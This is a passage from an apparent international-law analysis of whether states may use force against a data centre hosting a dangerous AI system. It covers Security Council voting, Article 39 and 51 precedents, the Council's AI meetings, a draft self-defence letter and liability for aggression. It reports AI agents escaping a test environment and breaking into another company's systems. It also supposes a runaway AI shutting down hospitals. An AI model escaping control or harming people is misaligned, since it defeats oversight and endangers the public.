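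The Council decides procedural questions, including whether to discuss a subject, by nine votes out of fifteen, and no state can veto the decision. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops near Ukraine, but the meeting went ahead because ten members voted to hold it. State H therefore cannot keep its data centre off the agenda by itself, even if it is a permanent member.

A finding under Article 39 also needs nine votes, but it fails if any permanent member votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. Once it has made the finding, the Council can call for provisional steps under Article 40, such as a pause in training while inspectors examine the system. Article 41 covers sanctions and lists cutting off "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" as an example. Those words would let the Council order every state to disconnect the data centre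 from the internet, though the drafters were thinking of cables and transmitters. The Council could also ban the sale of chips to the company. All members must carry out such orders, even if their trade agreements say otherwise.

The Council does not have to try sanctions before authorising force under Article 42. It has no army, so it authorises willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". Finding a threat to the peace does not by itself authorise force. In September 1998 the Council found that the situation in Kosovo threatened the peace, but it never authorised NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia the following year.

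State V's adviser should therefore read the verbs in a resolution closely. "Determines" signals a finding, "decides" usually signals a binding order, and "calls upon" is usually a request. Most lawyers do not read the Council's 2015 resolution on Islamic State as authorising force, because it only "calls upon" states to take "all necessary measures".

### Findings on disease and climate change

The Council has considered several dangers that nobody intended. Its wording has varied a great deal.

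| Text | Danger | Wording | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's statement, 31 January 1992 | Economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability | "have become threats to peace and security" | None; adopted by consensus |
| Resolution 1308, 17 July 2000 | HIV/AIDS | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | 15–0 |
| Resolution 2177, 18 September 2014 | Ebola | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | 15–0 |
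| Resolution 2532, 1 July 2020 | COVID-19 | "is likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | 15–0 |
| Draft resolution, 13 December 2021 | Climate change | "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability" | 12–2, with one abstention; vetoed |

The 1992 statement came from the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government. It is the broadest text on the list, and an advocate for State V would probably quote it first. But it is a statement of policy about kinds of instability, and it contains no measures and no finding about any particular situation.

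Only the Ebola resolution contains a finding in the language of Article 39. The Council "determined" that the outbreak's unprecedented extent was a threat to the peace after more than 2,000 people had died, mostly in three West African countries. It asked other states to send medical staff and supplies and to lift travel restrictions. It did not blame or threaten the three countries, and it did not cite Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains Articles 39 to 42. The resolution is State V's best precedent for the claim that an accident can threaten the peace, but it does not provide a precedent for bombing the place where the accident began.

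The COVID-19 resolution's weaker phrase, "likely to endanger", comes from Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, under which the Council can investigate and recommend but cannot impose sanctions or authorise force. The choice of words does not follow the number of deaths, since the pandemic had killed far more people than Ebola. The resolution demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on the Council's agenda, but it came more than three months after Guterres first appealed for a global ceasefire, largely because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. A fast-spreading AI system could do most of its damage during a delay that long.

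Ireland and Niger wrote the climate draft, and 113 states co-sponsored it. *Climate Change and Security* (2021), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, gives the draft's wording. Calling something a "key risk", as the draft did, is not an Article 39 finding, and the draft would only have asked the Secretary-General to build climate risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict. Russia still vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained, according to the Security Council's official record of its *8926th meeting* (2021).

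Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the approach a "ticking time bomb". He argued that because climate change affects the whole world, anyone could use it as a pretext to put almost any country on the Council's agenda. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, India did not want to hand the subject to a body that neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries, and China warned against "securitization". Niger asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not one on climate change.

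Governments could raise all these objections to a resolution on AI in general, since most countries have data centres or companies that use AI. They would find it harder to raise them against a resolution on one identified system in one building. State V should therefore ask the Council to deal with that system and leave the regulation of AI to other meetings.

None of the texts in the table authorised force against a state. If the Council authorised a strike on State H because of an accident, it would be using its powers in a new way. Article 42 allows that, but other members would want much better evidence than they needed for a request to send doctors.

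### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under a British presidency. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the Council of a risk of human extinction and suggested it form a working group on AI. The United Nations' summary of the debate, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, does not record any permanent member taking up extinction. Britain argued that AI would affect the Council's work, and China wanted leading companies to avoid technology that could have serious negative consequences. The United States and France talked mostly about peaceful uses, cyberattacks and weapons. Russia objected to duplicating the General Assembly's work on autonomous weapons.

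At the second meeting, which the United States convened in December 2024, Guterres urged the Council to help establish international guardrails, according to UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). Before the third meeting, in September 2025, members still disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI at all. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that some wanted the Council to anticipate new threats, while others, particularly Russia, preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised forums.

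By then a new American administration had taken a much harder line. Its representative told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" and "climate catastrophism" among the "dangers to progress", as quoted in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Yet in 2021 the United States had voted for the climate draft and condemned Russia's veto. A permanent member's position can change with its government, so State V should not assume it will last.

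On 31 December 2025, four members of the Council issued a joint statement promising to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's mandate. France was the only permanent member among them. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the four avoided taking a position on how to govern AI.

France then convened a meeting on 23 September 2026, the first at which the Council dealt specifically with the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The meeting followed a series of real incidents. *UN Security Council Hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*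 (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the danger an "unprecedented threat". But Bengio was briefing the Council, and only its members can make a finding under Article 39.

State V can get some idea of how the permanent members might vote from their replies. The Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) has the fullest list of these replies.

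- France's foreign minister wanted AI to develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks, and called for common rules under the UN.
- Britain's foreign secretary stressed safety, openness from companies and better protection against AI accidents.
- The American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes a warning from Kratsios that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".
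- Russia accepted that people must keep control of AI, but wanted each state to decide how, and any international talks to proceed by consensus.
- China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). It also asked for better emergency response and cooperation across borders.

France came closest to making a legal case for the Council's involvement. It argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. That argument is about people misusing AI, so it applies more to the gang that steals the system than to the accident in version 2. Liberia, an elected member, took a broader view. Its ambassador said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from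 tech leaders* (2026).

Some of the proposals at the meeting would help State V well before a vote. Bengio and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for shared systems for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei wanted states to be notified of incidents that matter to global security, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If these proposals were adopted, State V could bring the Council a record that other governments had already seen.

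Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security first met in November 2026. At a Council debate six days later, Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and for independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Neither meeting is known to have produced a finding that AI, or any AI system, threatens the peace.

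In September 2026 the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* called the Council's thinking about AI and Article 39 "underdeveloped". It argued that governments had designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that its members have no regular access to technical experts. The first problem comes from habit, since Article 39 requires neither an actor nor attribution, and the Ebola finding had neither. The lack of experts would matter more in version 1, because diplomats cannot judge a 10% estimate themselves. State V should therefore ask the UN's scientific panel, or other independent scientists, to review the estimate before the Council meets.

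### A host state with a veto

The Council route works best if State H is neither a permanent member nor protected by one. State V would still need nine votes, but in version 2 it could expect support from governments whose own hospitals were failing.

The United States and China dominate AI development, and both have a veto. If State H is the United States, it can veto the Article 39 finding, the sanctions and the authorisation of force. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement, chiefly under Chapter VI. Council members have seldom enforced this rule. At best, State V could use the rule to get a recommendation that State H admit inspectors, which State H could ignore.

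A permanent member may also use its veto to protect another state. If an American company trained its system in a data centre abroad, the United States could veto any measure against the host country.

The Council could still help State V, because a permanent member will not always want to use its veto. In version 2, American hospitals would be failing too, and the American government might welcome a resolution that made every other state switch off its copies at the same time. In version 1, it would have much less reason to cooperate, since State V would be asking it to give up a valuable project because of a forecast. An agreement between the two main powers may be more realistic than a resolution. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026.

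If both powers wanted to stop dangerous projects elsewhere, they could seek a Security Council resolution rather than rely on Article 51, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does. The resolution would need nine votes in all and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. It would bind states that had never signed the treaty, and the two powers would not have to argue that a training run is an armed attack.

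### What the General Assembly can do

If a veto blocks the Council, State V can turn to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. In 1950, during the Korean War, the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. It lets the Assembly take up a matter when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine members of the Council or a majority of the UN's members can call an emergency special session within 24 hours, and no state can veto the request.

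The procedure can work quickly. Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. Two days later the Council called an emergency session over Russia's objection, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Such resolutions do not bind states, and Russia did not withdraw.

State V would need the support of two thirds of the members voting. The Assembly could then recommend that State H suspend the training, that other states stop selling chips to the company, or that every government disconnect the system's servers. Many states could follow these recommendations without breaking any rule, since states are generally free to stop selling to each other unless a treaty obliges them to trade.

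The Assembly is much less useful for authorising an air strike. The 1950 resolution lets it recommend armed force "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression", but that wording leaves out a mere threat to the peace, which is all that versions 1 and 2 involve. In version 3 the Assembly might call State H an aggressor and recommend force, but State V would already have a right of self-defence and could ask other states for help. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that only the Security Council can require enforcement by coercive action. Most lawyers conclude that an Assembly recommendation cannot make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful, though 141 votes would certainly reduce the political damage.

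### Whether a blocked Council frees states to act

A state whose appeal to the Security Council has failed cannot fall back on self-defence unless there has been an armed attack. Under Article 51, the right of self-defence begins with an armed attack and lasts "until the Security Council has taken measures", so a victim can keep defending itself if the Council does nothing. An advocate for State V may cite the quoted words to argue that the Council's inaction is enough, but they only set when the right ends.

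A more ambitious argument starts from the Charter's purposes. The first, in Article 1, is to maintain peace, including through "effective collective measures for the prevention and removal of threats to the peace". Article 2(4) refers to force inconsistent with the UN's purposes, so it arguably does not forbid force that saves humanity. In 1984 the American lawyer W. Michael Reisman argued that states had accepted the ban on force as part of a system of collective security, and that lawyers should not apply it mechanically when that system fails. On this view, it would be absurd to let one government's veto protect a machine that may kill everyone.

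This is a serious argument, strongest in version 2 if State H is a permanent member that blocks every measure without good reason. But Article 1 calls for "collective" measures, and a strike that State V orders alone is not collective. The drafters also knew that the veto would sometimes paralyse the Council. They accepted this because the great powers would not have joined without a veto, and in Article 51 they kept a right to act alone against an armed attack. The Court rejected a similar argument in the Corfu Channel case, refusing to accept a right of forcible intervention "whatever be the present defects in international organization".

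Later practice supports the Court. In 2000, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation, the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. In 2004 the UN's High-level Panel told states to take distant dangers to the Council. It feared the consequences of letting each state decide for itself, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all", and it thought that if the Council refused to act, there would still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment.

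The Panel may be too confident about time in the case of AI, since the system might spread within days of the vote. Its concern about precedent applies more strongly. If a veto gave State V a right to bomb State H's data centre, State H could claim the same right against State V's laboratories after its own proposal failed. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so a strike on any of them could start a war that killed more people than the system would have.

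## Reporting the claim and having it judged

If State V bombs the data centre in State H without the Security Council's authorisation and calls the strike self-defence, Article 51 requires it to report the strike to the Council "immediately". State V's letter will become the main public record of its legal case, and State H's lawyers will search it for weaknesses.

### The duty to report

The Charter's drafters wanted the Council to learn of any fighting quickly so it could take over from the defending state. They set no format for the report. Green (2015), in *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions*, notes that the French text requires only that a state bring its measures to the Council's notice. Iraq sent 106 of the 200 reports he counted between 1998 and 2013. Excluding most of Iraq's letters and those that states sent before acting, the majority arrived within a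 week of the first use of force. The United States took ten days to report its 2026 strikes on Iran, according to McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*. Green found no case in which a state argued that a late report made self-defence unlawful.

In the Nicaragua case, the United States had not reported to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice was applying customary law, which contains no duty to report, so it did not treat the omission as a breach (para. 235). But it said that this conduct "hardly conforms" with a conviction that the United States was acting in collective self-defence. The Court found the omission all the more striking because the United States had itself told the Council that another state's failure to report contradicted that state's claim to self-defence.

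Most writers think that failing to report does not defeat a self-defence claim under Article 51 itself either, because an aggressor should not benefit from its victim's omission. Governments seem to agree. The Netherlands, for example, supported Turkey's 2008 operation against Kurdish fighters in Iraq although Turkey had not reported it. Reporting also does not make an unlawful strike lawful. State V should still report, because silence would suggest that it did not believe its own claim. If it sabotages the system secretly, it will have to choose between keeping the operation secret and reporting it to protect its legal position.

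States increasingly write to the Security Council before they use force. After Green removed Iraq's repeated letters, 97 reports remained. Of these, 41 referred to future action, and 39 of those 41 only reserved a general right of self-defence. State V could send such a letter in version 1. The letter would warn State H, but it would not give State V a right to strike, and State H might read it as a threat.

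The right of self-defence lasts until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". The Charter does not specify who decides when that has happened. During the Falklands war in 1982, Britain argued that only measures that are "actually effective" end the right. In *The Right to Self-Defense Once the Security Council Takes Action* (1996), Malvina Halberstam goes further, arguing that a state keeps its right even after the Council has taken measures. If the Council orders every government to disconnect the escaped system, State V must stop using force on a strict reading, but may continue until the order works on the British one. If State V is a permanent member, it can also veto the measures that would end its right.

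### What a usable letter contains

Dinstein thought that a plain notice of self-defence satisfies Article 51, and most states send little more. Only three of the 200 reports Green studied mentioned proportionality. In 1998 Eritrea sent eleven pages about its war with Ethiopia, but only one line covered its own military response. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says a state must give the Council a compelling legal justification, though the text of Article 51 does not require this. State V still has good reason to write a fuller letter, because it would have to prove its case in court anyway. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025) recommends as much detail as a sensitive operation allows, particularly about the law.

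State V's report should describe the attack, with dates and damage, and say who carried it out and who the victim was. If another state asked State V for help, the report should include the request. It should also explain why nothing short of force would have worked, identify the target of State V's response, and set limits on what State V will do next. The limits can be brief. In its letter of 8 January 2020 about its missile strike on an American air base in Iraq, Iran wrote that it "took and concluded" its response, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (2020). By writing "concluded", Iran told the United States that no more missiles were coming.

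State V should also ask for a Council meeting, because a self-defence report does not trigger one automatically.

### A letter for version 2

The draft below adds some invented details to version 2. State V has fired one missile at the data centre and is reporting the strike the next day. The middle column marks each sentence that asserts a contested rule or a fact that State V has not yet proved.

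| State V's letter | Mark | State H's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Since 2 May an AI system running partly in State H has shut down hospitals and power grids in State V, and 900 patients have died." | Unproved fact | The system has shut down our hospitals too. State V has not shown how many of the 900 died because of it, or that the copy in our data centre killed anyone. |
| "The scale and effects of these events make them an armed attack." | Contested rule | The Court used that measure for an operation by armed men. Nobody is conducting this one, and an epidemic could have the same effects. |
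| "The author of the attack is the system itself." | Contested rule | No court or government is known to have treated a machine as an attacker. State V has in effect admitted that we did not attack it. |
| "State V is a victim whether or not the system singled it out." | Contested rule | The Court asked whether Iran had aimed its mines at the United States. This system has aimed at no state in particular. |
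| "State W has asked State V in writing for help." | None, if State V attaches the request | State W can ask for help against an armed attack. Its request does not prove that there was one. |
| "On 4 May State V asked State H to shut down the data centre, and State H would not or could not do so." | Unproved fact | We asked for technical evidence and were moving an ambulance service off the servers. We needed two more days. |
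| "State V therefore had a right to use force in State H without its consent." | Contested rule | Many states reject this rule, and its supporters apply it only after an armed attack. |
| "No peaceful measure could have stopped the system in time." | Unproved fact | State V could have waited two days, helped us to disconnect the building, or joined the other host states in a simultaneous shutdown. |
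| "At 04:00 on 9 May State V fired one missile at the data centre." | None | We agree. It killed eleven people. |
| "The strike was proportionate, because it has slowed the system and saved lives." | Unproved fact | Copies in other states took over the work within hours. |
| "State V will fire again only if the system returns to this site, and will stop once the Council has taken the necessary measures." | None | State V means to decide for itself when either of these things has happened. |
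| "If there was no armed attack, State V pleads necessity." | Contested rule | The plea cannot excuse the bombing of another state. |

State V could prove every disputed fact in this letter and still lose. Better logs and death certificates would strengthen its account of the harm but would not establish that there was an attacker. If State V deleted the sentence that names the system as the attacker, it would have no self-defence claim. If investigators found that a gang was running the system, State V could name the gang instead. Its claim would still depend on a contested rule, that non-state groups can commit armed attacks, but many governments accept that rule.

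The adviser would have done best to recommend a remote shutdown instead of a missile. State V could then have written a much shorter letter, relying on necessity and offering compensation.

State H's lawyers could model their reply on Just Security's response to the American letter of 10 March 2026, whose writer had helped draft such letters. The United States cited attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis but did not explain why these legally counted as attacks by Iran. It also referred to an "ongoing" armed conflict. Just Security answered that the existence of a conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, not whether a state had a right to start it. State V might similarly cite an "ongoing emergency". State H should reply that an emergency explains why State V was afraid but does not show that anyone attacked it.

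### Other governments and the meaning of silence

Other governments will probably judge the letter first. Their reactions can affect the law as well as State V's reputation, because treaty interpretation takes account of later practice that shows the parties' agreement. If five governments support State V, twelve protest and the other 174 say nothing, State V will be tempted to count the 174 as supporters.

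*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) examines this problem in the law on the use of force. By silence, they mean the lack of a publicly discernible response to another state's conduct or legal position. They conclude that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect. As they explain in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, silence is normal because no government could comment on everything other governments do.

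Courts have sometimes read silence as acceptance, but mainly in territorial disputes between two states over events of the nineteenth or early twentieth century, as Danae Azaria points out in a paper for the Council of Europe. A state that watches its neighbour build a lighthouse on an island they both claim has an obvious reason to object. A distant government with no interest in State H's data centre has little reason to comment, and may depend on State V for trade or protection.

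Silence would be better evidence of acceptance if State V had made one clear legal claim, and if governments with a stake in the answer had read it and had time to respond. The draft letter contains five contested claims, so a government that says nothing might accept the one about necessity and reject the one about machines, or it might only sympathise with a country whose patients are dying. State V should therefore ask friendly governments to state which rule they accept. It should also consider whether it wants them to accept the rule, since State H could later use it to justify bombing a data centre in State V.

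### The Council and the Court

All Council members receive State V's letter, and their legal advisers usually discuss such letters informally, but often the Council does nothing more. Green found that no formal Council decision between 1998 and 2013 referred to a self-defence report, although 42 resolutions dealt with events described in such reports. The Council can still reject a claim, as it did after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, but a permanent member can veto any resolution that criticises its own strike.

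State H may prefer to sue in the International Court of Justice, which can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, by a general declaration, in a treaty or for this dispute alone. State H's lawyers should therefore look through its old treaties with State V. Iran brought the Oil Platforms case under a treaty of friendship and commerce, so the Court could decide only whether the United States had broken that treaty. A reservation can also narrow the dispute, as the United States' reservation did in the Nicaragua case. If the Court has jurisdiction, State V cannot stop the case by staying away. The judgment is final and binding, but only the Security Council can enforce it. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment.

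The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on the scope of Article 51, an idea that Just Security raises. State V could not veto the request. The opinion would not bind State V, but it would be much harder to dismiss than a protest from State H.

### Stopping and paying compensation

If the claim fails and no other excuse applies, State V has used force unlawfully. It must stop and repair the damage. If the strike was grave enough, it was also an armed attack on State H, which may then act in self-defence if it needs to prevent another. To show that need, State H could quote the letter in which State V says it will fire again if the system returns.

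Congo's case against Uganda gives some idea of how much a state can owe for using force unlawfully. The ICJ held in 2005 that Uganda had violated the ban on force and owed reparation, but it did not fix the sum until 9 February 2022. According to its press release, the Court awarded $225 million for damage to persons, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for damage to natural resources. Uganda had to pay the total of $325 million in five annual instalments, with 6% interest on any late payment. The last instalment fell due on 1 September 2026.

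Congo received about 3% of the $11 billion it had asked for. According to The Phnom Penh Post, the judges held that Congo had not proved Uganda directly responsible for more than 15,000 deaths, a small part of the war's estimated toll. State H would face a similar problem of proof because its hospitals were failing before the missile arrived. It would have to separate the harm State V did from the harm the system did.

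State H may owe money too. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* points out that in 2005 the Court found that Uganda and Congo had each broken international law and owed the other reparation. If State H ignored clear warnings about the company, State V could claim against it for failing to prevent the disaster, even though that failure did not justify the missile.

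### Criminal liability for aggression

State V's leaders could also face prosecution. The International Criminal Court, a separate court in The Hague, tries individuals under a treaty called the Rome Statute. The Asser Institute's *Crime of aggression* quotes Article 8 bis of the Statute, which covers planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression. The article applies only to a person who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. A president or defence minister could qualify, but the officer who launched the missile almost certainly could not. The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the Charter by its "character, gravity and scale".

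When governments adopted the definition in 2010, they agreed that a court must consider all the circumstances, including the gravity of the acts and their consequences, according to the text reprinted in The Advocate. They also agreed that none of the three components is enough by itself. Prosecutors would struggle to show a manifest violation if State V, after warning State H, fired one missile at one building to save patients. They would have a much stronger case if State V bombed data centres in thirty states, or used the emergency to destroy a rival's AI industry.

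A trial is unlikely in any case. Unless the Security Council refers the situation, the International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of a state outside the Rome Statute for aggression, and China, Russia and the United States are all outside it. Only 49 states had ratified the aggression amendments by July 2025, according to *Lessons learnt from the Kampala amendments, ratification procedures and their implementation* (Al-Haq and other NGOs, 2025). Germany, Costa Rica and three other states proposed wider jurisdiction that month. ASIL reports that the court's member states disagreed and postponed the proposal to a special session in 2029.

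### Whether an honest mistake helps

Suppose State V had good evidence that State H's army was directing the system, but learned after the strike that nobody was. On the strict view, which Leys takes, this mistake of fact does not relieve State V of responsibility. But after the United States shot down Iran Air Flight 655, several governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to accept that a state might not be responsible when it makes such a mistake. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, it also matters whether a state's belief in an attack was reasonable on the information it had at the time.

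Marko Milanovic, who has studied the question most closely, tentatively favours a narrow exception for honest and reasonable mistakes made when a state must react without time to deliberate. The exception might cover a warship's captain with four minutes to decide. State V waited five days after asking State H to act, so it would have to explain why it did not use the time to check. In the Oil Platforms case, the Court required the United States to prove that an attack by Iran had taken place, which suggests that a reasonable belief would not have been enough.

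In version 2, State V's mistake is one of law. It knows that nobody is directing the system but believes that the disaster is an armed attack anyway. Even a sincere mistake of law does not excuse a state, and it would not help State V's leaders much either. Prosecutors would have to prove that the leaders knew the facts that made the strike a manifest violation, but not that they knew the strike was illegal. A president who wrongly believed that State H's army was behind the system might therefore have a defence, but one who knew that nobody was directing it and misread Article 51 would not.
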